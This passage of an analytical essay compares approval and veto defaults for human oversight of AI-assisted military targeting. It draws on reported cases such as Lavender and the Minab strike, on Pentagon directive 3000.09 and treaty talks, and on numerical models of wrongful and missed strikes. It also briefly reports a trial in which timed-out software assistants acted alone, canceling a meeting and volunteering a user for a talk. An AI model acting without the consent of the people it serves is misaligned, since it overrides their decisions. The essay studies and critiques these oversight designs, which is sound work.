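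The officials' account still shows how an approval can fail when the approver relies on an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) describes satellite images that showed a playground, walls and separate entrances years before the attack. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the place as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Studying that entry for longer would not have given an officer more reason to refuse the strike, but a recent image might have done so within seconds.

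Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying intelligence deficiencies. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

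### When approval works like an unused veto

Villar doubts that approving a finished target profile involves any real legal assessment, and calls such approval "nominal input". Whether an attack is lawful may depend on circumstances that the profile leaves out. A civilian who takes part in the fighting, for example, loses protection only while doing so. An officer who sees only the profile can't judge this, however long the review lasts.

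Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes three tests for whether human control is real. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommended the target, have enough time for a legal assessment, and be free to reject the recommendation. If the +972 Magazine sources are right, Lavender's reviewers failed at least the first, since they didn't have to ask why the program had marked someone.

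If an officer approves every nomination, the results are the same as under a veto rule where nobody vetoes anything. But as with permission prompts for coding agents, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that the review was careless.

A better way to tell a veto default from affirmative consent is to look at which answer an officer has to justify. The sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's selections as orders. Officers could approve a target after one quick check, but presumably needed a reason to reject one. This is how a veto rule works, even if the officer has to press "approve". It also reverses the legal starting point, because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian.

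Even an approval that takes only seconds differs from a veto rule. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve at most 180 targets an hour, and if nobody is on duty, nothing gets approved. The approval can also leave a record of who was responsible, and commanders can require a longer check without changing the software.

A few seconds of review can be enough, as Reynolds's drone simulator showed for images that were easy to tell apart. Twenty seconds is plenty of time to recognize a male voice, but no one can tell from the sound of a voice whether the speaker belongs to Hamas.

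The old, slow procedure also limited how many people the army could attack. In a 2021 book on AI, the commander of Unit 8200 called human staff a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the number of targets as a separate issue from how people respond to recommendations, since software can increase the number of lawful targets an army can find and attack. Even if officers approved only militants, a much longer list could mean many more bombed homes and dead relatives.

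### The other checks

The main reply to this criticism is that the officer's quick approval is only one check among several. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states that only a commander can make the IDF's final decision to use force. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says Lavender's list could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigate every name on it. It finds the Israeli military's account partly compatible with the newspapers', and raises the question of whether anyone vets the targets again before they go to the team that handles the strike.

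B., one of the +972 Magazine sources, said that his approval also depended on a check of collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians. The sources said that the army at first allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said that when the limit fell to five, it was "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. This check apparently stopped strikes, but the sources gave no sign that the identity check stopped many.

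But an estimate of civilian deaths can't correct a mistaken identity. If Lavender marked a baker who lived alone, the estimate would be zero, because the calculation would count the baker as a militant. Legal review has the same weakness if the lawyer accepts the identification as fact.

The benefit of adding checks depends on whether they use different information. Suppose that three reviewers each catch half of the misidentified targets. If their mistakes are independent, one in eight gets through:

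0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

If they all read the same faulty record and miss the same targets, half get through, although each strike has three approvals.

A commander who decides just before the attack can use newer information, such as whether the man has left the house since the alert. According to +972 Magazine, the army several times bombed a house when the target was not there, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

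Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human decision should not be the main safeguard. He says an operator under stress has no more information than the system and can process less data. He wants commanders to decide in advance how many missed threats and how much civilian harm they will accept, and he wants operators to watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong.

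This is a good argument against relying on final human approval, but control in advance can also fail. According to the sources, the army had tested Lavender on a sample, accepted an error rate of about 10 percent and set a threshold. Officers then lowered the threshold when they ran out of targets. For Santoro's approach to work, somebody would have needed the authority to refuse that change. People also sometimes have information that the system lacks, as the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab apparently did.

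### Would soldiers refuse?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, a tendency to distrust advice because it comes from an algorithm, rather than automation bias, which can lead officers to approve whatever a machine proposes. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

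These results make it less likely that soldiers generally defer to AI. But the participants were in an experiment, where no superior demanded more targets and nobody told them to treat the output as an order. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, the officers who used Lavender approved its targets quickly because the army had told them that one check was enough, not because they personally trusted algorithms.

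A reviewer can also distrust the system without judging its nominations well. Refusing 30 percent of all nominations, good and bad alike, reduces wrongful strikes only by reducing strikes overall. The researchers say that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but a convincing explanation of a faulty nomination could also lead a skeptical officer to approve it. According to a comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, participants who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. If so, the mood that the officers described after October 7 may have mattered as much as the software.

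### Records that could settle the question

Neither military appears to have published figures on how its staff review nominations. The refusal rate would be the most useful figure, but only alongside an independent judgment of which nominations were wrong. To get that judgment, an army could give new analysts a random sample of approved and refused nominations, with full access to the intelligence and no knowledge of the original decisions. The first review was a real check, even if it took 20 seconds, if the reviewers refused most of the bad nominations and few of the good ones, but it did nothing to separate militants from civilians if they refused both at the same rate.

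The time per decision would help explain the result. Software can record when an officer opened a nomination, which images or reports the officer viewed, and when the officer approved it. A long review can still be poor if the officer never opens the underlying evidence. Investigations of a random sample of strikes would add the errors that every reviewer missed, whereas an army that investigates only after a public outcry will miss many of its mistakes.

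Staffs could collect some of this data in peacetime by planting false nominations in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. The published assessment of the exercises with the 20-person staff, as CSIS quotes it, compares performance and staff size but doesn't mention such a test.

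## What military directives and treaty drafts require

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not require a human to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, and most weapons that can select their own targets need extra review before the armed forces may use them.

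### Who selects the target

Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

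Semi-autonomous weapons roughly follow the approval rule, and operator-supervised ones roughly follow the veto rule. A drone that finds a truck and waits for its operator to press "approve" is semi-autonomous. If engineers replace the button with a countdown, the same drone with the same software becomes an autonomous weapon, because it can attack without operator input.

Semi-autonomous weapons fit the affirmative consent model only roughly, because the operator has to select the target but doesn't have to order the shot. The software may find targets, rank them and decide when to fire. One selection can cover a whole formation of tanks, much as "cleared to engage" covers several attacks in close air support. But a selection can't cover every tank of a certain model, since the machine would then be choosing which tanks to attack.

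A weapon can count as operator-supervised without a veto window. For example, a level 7 weapon would qualify if the operator could destroy its missile in flight soon enough.

The directive also sets no minimum time for selecting a target. It allows software to cue targets to operators, so an operator who accepts a nominated target after one second has still formally selected it. It applies only to weapon systems, which probably excludes software that only compiles target lists. Hurried approvals like those reported in current wars would therefore violate the directive only if they fell short of its general standards of care and judgment.

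### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive's best-known standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define the phrase. Officials reviewing a new weapon must check that its design allows such judgment in both planning and use. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may operate could therefore meet the standard without seeing any particular target.

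A more concrete requirement is that a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone sent to hunt launchers in one valley for an hour would have to stop or get operator input when the hour was up. So even a weapon that normally fires by itself must switch to something like the approval rule when it reaches its limits.

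Controls must also clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such controls might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" without realizing that the system would then fire.

The directive also treats missed strikes as a problem. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so officials have to decide for each weapon how many missed strikes they would accept to prevent one wrongful strike.

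### Approving the weapon instead of the strike

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

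This is an approval rule, since a weapon can't go ahead if the officials do nothing. But they approve a type of weapon, not each attack. A weapon needs only two of these approvals, however often it fires, unless someone substantially changes its software, targets or operating environment. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

| Type of weapon | Operator's part | Nearest rule | Senior review |
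|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group | Approval | No |
| Operator-supervised, in exempt defensive uses against equipment | Can end an engagement | Veto | No |
| Operator-supervised, in most other uses | Can end an engagement | Veto | Yes |
| Autonomous without supervision, using lethal force | May have no part after activation | Neither | Yes |

These rules give designers of offensive weapons a reason to keep the "approve" button, because replacing it with a countdown would trigger two rounds of senior review. Designers of missile defenses don't have the same reason, because operator-supervised weapons are exempt from that review when they defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which operators may be unable to approve every shot. The 2023 edition also exempts weapons that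 defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review.

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The corresponding passage in the edition that the U.S. Department of Defense replaced in 2023 ruled out "selecting humans as targets". Neither wording protects everyone a defensive weapon might kill, because a crewed aircraft is still equipment. The two jets that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 would have counted as materiel.

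Under the limit, autonomous weapons that target people need senior review but are not banned. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the defense news site Breaking Defense that the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as the robot defended itself only against equipment.

The older edition also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. The 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definitions have much the same effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when an enemy jams its link would count as autonomous, and an offensive one would need senior review.

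### Claims about a human in the loop

Pentagon officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the often-cited requirement for a human in the loop doesn't exist. He was the Pentagon official responsible for the policy when the department began its last revision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier edition.

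Horowitz is right about the text. The official's statement could be true in the weak sense that a person activates every weapon, but that would also be true of a weapon that then fires for hours without further human approval. The statement is better evidence of how the Pentagon wants people to see its current practice than of what its policy requires.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The 2023 edition appears to be the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

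Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, hoping that a host country would then expel US forces. This danger is greater under a veto default, because once an enemy has deceived the software, the strike goes ahead if the operator fails to respond. Under the approval rule, the enemy must also deceive the operator.

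The military has already revised a related document, its joint targeting doctrine, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes the revision, which was approved in April 2026. It contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move toward the veto rule, or past it if the person monitoring has no time to intervene before the system acts.

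The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting that also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine is therefore evidence of what military planners expect, but not evidence that the default for today's strikes has changed.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States has made a firmer commitment on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end their use. A December 2024 defense law includes a statement of policy that refers to the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. Silence is not a positive action, so this principle calls for affirmative consent rather than a veto default.

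The promise about "informing" the president covers the assessment of warnings as well as the final order. A president who trusts a false warning may consent to a launch in response to an attack that isn't happening. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado apparently made the same kind of mistake. People who help assess the warning have a chance to catch the error earlier.

Time pressure alone evidently doesn't determine which default a government chooses. A president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and that kind of time limit justifies automatic fire for missile defenses. But a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and start a war, so the United States accepts the risk of a late response.

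Part of the written basis for this commitment may no longer be in force. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework alongside its National Security Memorandum-25 that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it calls for might. The statement by Congress doesn't depend on either memorandum.

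### A limit in a supplier's contract

A company can also try to restrict autonomous strikes through its contract with the military. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused changes to its Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its AI models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's new policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

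A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" terms can't insist that a human approve each strike unless the law or the directive requires it. Anthropic's safeguards could have added a restriction that the directive lacks.

It is less clear whether those safeguards would have ruled out a veto default. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous". A drone that fires at the end of a countdown is autonomous by its definition, but someone could argue that it isn't fully autonomous because the operator can cancel the shot. A contract to guarantee affirmative consent would need to specify what happens when the operator does nothing. This dispute is one reason to define such terms more exactly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the Pentagon's own definitions.

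The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. This makes military sense, because a supplier could otherwise stop an operation it knows little about. But the requirement leaves the choice of default almost entirely to the government.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

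The group's draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It characterized autonomous weapons as those that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It also proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Like the American standard, the wording on judgment and control could allow either default, because a commander might exercise both by setting the limits beforehand.

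Governments and NATO use similar phrases to describe the human role. The Cove reports that 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while Britain's military guidance refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies what a weapon should do when its operator does not respond, although "control" sounds stricter than "oversight" or "judgment".

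The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the expert group that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. This is a reasonable objection to a single rule, since a ship's crew facing a missile has far less time to decide than an analyst investigating a suspected militant. But a treaty could set different defaults for different uses, as the Pentagon's directive already does with its exemptions.

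The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also asks states to treat weapons differently, prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly and restricting the rest. The ban on those that target people would in effect require affirmative consent for attacks on people, since a human would have to select each target or specific group. For the remaining weapons, the ICRC called in 2021 for effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time, which a well-designed veto could provide.

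The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

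About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

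Other countries besides the three named in November have also resisted a treaty. In 2023, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed ten states that had consistently done so, including China, India and Britain. These states could refuse to join a binding protocol even if the experts recommend one in 2028.

### Two people for a face match

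The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows that a law can be much more specific about approval, although it doesn't cover strikes because it excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. For civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article doesn't require a veto window, so the system may act before anyone presses the button.

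The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Once the high-risk rules apply, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the organization using the system acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, which may exempt many of the most serious uses.

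Requiring two approvals prevents some wrongful actions but causes more missed ones. Suppose that each person confirms 90 percent of true matches and 30 percent of false ones, and that they judge independently:

true matches confirmed by both = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent

false matches confirmed by both = 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent

Adding a second approver reduces the share of false matches that lead to action from 30 to 9 percent, but raises the share of true matches that get no action from 10 to 19 percent. It also takes longer if the two people work one after the other. If each review takes sixty seconds and a truck will reach a wood in ninety, two operators could both approve the strike in time only if they studied the image simultaneously.

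## One hundred target nominations under each rule

To compare wrongful and missed strikes under each rule, suppose software nominates 100 targets in a day, of which 90 are valid and 10 are mistakes, and operators have time to review only half of the nominations. The numbers are illustrative, although one in ten is also the error rate that +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
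|---|---|---|
| N | Nominations | 100 |
| e | Share of nominations that are wrong | 0.1 |
| r | Share that an operator reviews in time | 0.5 |
| d | Share of wrong nominations that a reviewer catches | 0.6 |
| f | Share of valid nominations that a reviewer refuses | 0.2 |

Under the approval rule, the system attacks only what an operator has reviewed and accepted:

wrongful strikes = N × e × r × (1 − d) = 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2

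valid strikes = N × (1 − e) × r × (1 − f) = 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36

Under the veto rule, it attacks everything except what an operator has reviewed and refused:

wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − r × d) = 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 7

valid strikes = N × (1 − e) × (1 − r × f) = 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81

### The fifty that nobody reviews

The two rules lead to different outcomes only for the 50 nominations that nobody reviews, of which 45 are valid and five are wrong. The system attacks all 50 under the veto rule and none under the approval rule.

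Let k be the number of valid strikes a commander would give up to avoid one wrongful strike. The veto rule does better only if:

5 × k < 45, or k < 9

The general threshold is (1 − e) ÷ e, where e is the share of nominations that are wrong, so it doesn't depend on r, d or f. Training reviewers to catch more mistakes prevents the same number of wrongful strikes under both rules, so it gives no reason to switch. A better target recognizer does give a reason to switch, because it lowers e and so raises the threshold. The threshold rises to 49 if 2 percent of nominations are wrong and falls to about 2.3 if 30 percent are wrong.

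The MIT drone simulation scored a wrongful strike and a missed strike about equally, so k was close to 1 and the scoring favored a veto. A commander who considered a wrongful strike ten times as bad as a missed one would narrowly prefer affirmative consent.

Strictly, e should be the share of mistakes among the nominations that nobody reviews. If operators deal with the clear images first, the nominations they leave will be more doubtful. With ten mistakes among the 50 unreviewed nominations, the threshold would be only 4.

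The best order for reviewing nominations also depends on the rule. Operators should start with the most doubtful nominations under the veto rule, because any they don't reach go ahead, and with the most promising under the approval rule, because any they don't reach are dropped. If they can sort the 100 nominations into a doubtful half with eight mistakes and a promising half with two, the veto rule gives 5.2 wrongful and 81.6 valid strikes, and the approval rule gives 0.8 and 38.4. Under each rule, that means fewer wrongful strikes and more valid ones than when operators review nominations at random.

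### When neither rule is best

A commander could also let the system attack all 100 targets without review, or attack none of them. With the same numbers, the best choice depends on k:

| A wrongful strike is as bad as losing | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 valid strikes | Attack everything without review |
| 3 to 9 valid strikes | Veto rule |
| 9 to 18 valid strikes | Approval rule |
| More than 18 valid strikes | Attack nothing |

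The first threshold is 3 because the reviewers refuse three wrong nominations and nine valid ones. If a wrongful strike is less than three times as bad as a missed one, these refusals do more harm than good. The last threshold is 18 because the approval rule still results in one wrongful strike for every 18 valid ones. A commander who considers a wrongful strike 20 times as bad as a missed one shouldn't use this system even with human approval. If the reviewers caught 90 percent of wrong nominations instead of 60, the last threshold would rise to 72.

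*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses similar reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a system. The choice depends on how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, the benefit of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones. If a wrong nomination counts as a failure, e is the prior probability, 1 − d is the reviewer's miss rate and f is the reviewer's false alarm rate.

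Sheridan and Parasuraman add that the method can compare different modes of automation. To compare defaults, one can count silence as an answer. An unanswered mistake is then a miss under the veto rule, and an unanswered valid nomination is a false alarm under the approval rule:

| Rule | Misses: wrong nominations that go ahead | False alarms: valid nominations that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 20% | 60% |
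| Veto | 70% | 10% |

The operators look overcautious under one rule and careless under the other, although their judgment is the same.

### How long to wait for an answer

The share of nominations that operators review depends on how long they have. A simple assumption is that an operator who hasn't yet decided is equally likely to do so in each second that follows:

r = 1 − exp(−w ÷ t)

Here w is the length of the veto window, or of the time available for an approval, and t is the average time an operator needs to reach a decision. If t is 60 seconds and the other values stay the same, the results are:

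| Window | Share reviewed | Approval rule: wrongful / valid | Veto rule: wrongful / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 0.3 / 5.8 | 9.5 / 88.6 |
| 30 seconds | 39% | 1.6 / 28.3 | 7.6 / 82.9 |
| 90 seconds | 78% | 3.1 / 55.9 | 5.3 / 76.0 |
| 180 seconds | 95% | 3.8 / 68.4 | 4.3 / 72.9 |

The choice of rule matters a great deal with a five-second window but very little with a three-minute one. With unlimited time, either rule would result in four wrongful strikes and 72 valid ones.

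The formula gives a relatively high share of completed reviews for short windows because it allows some very quick decisions. If every proper review took exactly 60 seconds, none would be completed in a 30-second window. The average, t, must also include the time a nomination waits behind others, so it rises when several trucks appear at once.

Waiting for better data can also leave the operator less time to review a target. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) points out that a car's computer can reduce false alarms by judging the traffic as late as possible, but this gives the driver less time to react to a warning. Suppose the software tracks the truck for 30 of its ninety seconds before nominating it, and doing this for every target halves the share of mistaken nominations. Under the veto rule, wrongful strikes fall from 5.3 to 3.1 and valid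 ones rise from 76 to 83. Under the approval rule, wrongful strikes fall from 3.1 to 1.3, but valid ones also fall, from 56 to 48, because operators finish fewer reviews.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a trial of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Researchers gave each member of a group an assistant that handled tasks such as rescheduling meetings. At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted by itself. Under this rule, one assistant wrongly canceled the group's weekly meeting and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

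Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. By the formula above, 63 percent of desk answers would arrive within a five-minute window, but only 8 percent of handheld answers would, so handheld users would have little chance to veto a nomination before the countdown ended.

Scerri and colleagues also worked out that a machine should eventually stop waiting and take over if the expected harm from further delay exceeds the benefit of the human's better decision. It should leave the decision with the human indefinitely if the harm from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant. When a truck is nearing a wood, the harm from delay rises sharply at a known moment. For a suspected militant whose membership won't change overnight, it rises slowly if at all, so there is little reason for a countdown.

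In the model, the five-minute rule worked well when the human's decisions were about as good as the machine's, and very badly when the human's were about ten times better. The measure of quality takes into account how serious mistakes are, so this result is a warning about strikes, where a mistake can do great harm.

They also considered buying time, for example by postponing the meeting. This helped most when the user was neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer. A second drone that could follow the truck beyond the wood would also buy time. The tactic needs a limit, though, because one assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

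### When the rule changes how people review

So far the reviewers have been equally careful under both rules, which may not be realistic. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which people's prior beliefs and the downsides they expect from errors and interventions affect how they interpret what they see. An operator who takes a countdown as a sign that commanders want the strike may demand stronger evidence before stopping it, which would lower both d and f.

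Under the approval rule, the greater danger is haste. Commanders who want more strikes have to get more approvals, so they may press their staff to work faster. Suppose the operators answer all 100 nominations but catch only one mistake in ten and never refuse a valid target (r = 1, d = 0.1, f = 0):

wrongful strikes = 100 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 9

valid strikes = 100 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 90

This is two more wrongful strikes than careful reviewers allowed under the veto rule. A catch rate of one in ten is plausible, since Anthropic's paid testers rejected only about 14 percent of plainly dangerous commands. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for people's attention.

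The same hurried operators would do just as badly with a veto, because the default has no effect when they answer every nomination. The example therefore counts against the approval rule only if the rule causes the haste. Reynolds's students were about equally accurate under both rules, but they had plenty of time and no superior demanding more targets.

If hasty operators accept nominations at random, they have to approve more than 70 of the 100 before the approval rule causes more wrongful strikes than the veto rule's seven. An army could prevent this many approvals by limiting how many targets each operator may approve in an hour, though it would miss more valid targets.

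*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests detecting careless review by comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. In the example, careful reviewers refuse 24 percent of the nominations they review, and hurried reviewers refuse 1 percent. If 10 percent of the nominations are wrong, a refusal rate of 1 percent means that most mistakes are getting through. A rate of 24 percent does not prove that reviewers are catching the mistakes, because they could reach it by refusing at random.

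### Mixed designs

A commander can also use different rules for different nominations, or add conditions to a rule.

One option is to keep the countdown but let a nomination expire without a strike if no one approves it. This is the approval rule with a deadline, so it again produces two wrongful and 36 valid strikes. The deadline stops an operator from approving an old nomination after the launcher has left and a farm truck has parked in its place.

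A bolder version would fire at the end of the countdown if the operator had at least opened the nomination. If operators had opened half of the 50 nominations they didn't decide on, this would add 2.5 wrongful strikes and 22.5 valid ones, so the threshold would still be nine. But nominations that an operator has studied without deciding are probably harder than average. If 30 percent of them are wrong, the operator's hesitation is a reason not to fire, and the threshold drops to 2.3.

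In aviation, by contrast, a person's hesitation can be a reason to let the computer act. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyzed a takeoff in which an engine failure warning sounds and the pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop. The pilot should have authority while the aircraft is well below the speed at which stopping becomes unsafe, but close to that speed the computer should take over if the pilot may hesitate. A late decision can be disastrous whether the right choice was to stop or to continue, whereas an operator who holds fire usually loses only the target.

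A second option is to use the veto rule only for defined defensive cases. Inagaki describes a similar division between two modes of Aegis, a naval air defense system. In one, the weapon process is automatic, but an operator must press the fire button. In the other, the ship defends itself without an operator because there may be no time for one to intervene.

Suppose 20 of the 100 nominations are incoming missiles, 2 percent of these are wrong, and the total number of mistakes is still ten. Using a veto for the missiles and approval for the other 80 would result in 2.2 wrongful strikes and 45.8 valid ones. Compared with requiring approval for everything, this adds 49 valid strikes for each additional wrongful one. A missile that gets through may also do more harm than an ordinary target that escapes, which would strengthen the case for a veto.

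These gains depend on the software identifying missiles correctly. In 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. At that rate, the threshold would be only 4.5.

The veto rule may also take up more attention than it seems to. Inagaki reports a simulated nuclear reactor emergency in which level 6 completed the procedure fastest on average, but level 7, which has no veto window, imposed the least mental workload. If operators ignored the missiles and spent all 50 reviews on the other 80 nominations, wrongful strikes would rise to 2.8 and valid ones to 54.8.

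A third option is to require two approvals where a wrongful strike would be especially harmful, such as near a hospital. Suppose this applies to 20 nominations with the usual error rate, that the reviewers judge independently, and that the second review causes no delay:

| Design | Wrongful strikes | Valid strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for everything | 2.0 | 36.0 |
| Veto for everything | 7.0 | 81.0 |
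| Veto for 20 missiles, approval for the rest | 2.2 | 45.8 |
| Approval, with a second approval for 20 high-cost targets | 1.8 | 34.6 |

The second approval is worthwhile if a wrongful strike on one of these targets is more than six times as bad as a missed one. With a fixed staff, it also takes about eight reviews away from other nominations, which prevents another five or six valid strikes. A commander might well accept that loss for a target near a hospital, but probably not for every truck.

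### Shared mistakes and longer lists

An average error rate doesn't show how many wrongful strikes can happen on a single bad day. Suppose every nomination is valid on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth a software fault makes all 100 wrong. The average error rate is still 10 percent, but on the tenth day the approval rule produces 20 wrongful strikes and the veto rule produces 70. Operators may notice after the first few strikes that something is wrong, and under the approval rule they can still prevent more of the rest.

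Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that a car's checks on the traffic and on the driver fail independently, which lets them multiply the probabilities. But if reviewers rely on the same outdated database as the targeting software, d may be close to zero for mistakes caused by that database.

The calculation also holds the number of nominations fixed, although faster software can produce more of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very damaging, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper adds that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so a more accurate machine may also lower d.

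Suppose the software nominates 300 targets with an error rate of 5 percent, and the staff can still review only 50. Wrongful strikes fall from two to one under the approval rule, because the number of reviews limits the number of attacks, but rise from seven to 13.5 under the veto rule. The threshold rises to 19 because each unreviewed nomination is now more likely to be valid. But if commanders press the same staff to approve all 300, and the reviewers catch only one mistake in ten, the approval rule also produces 13.5 wrongful strikes.
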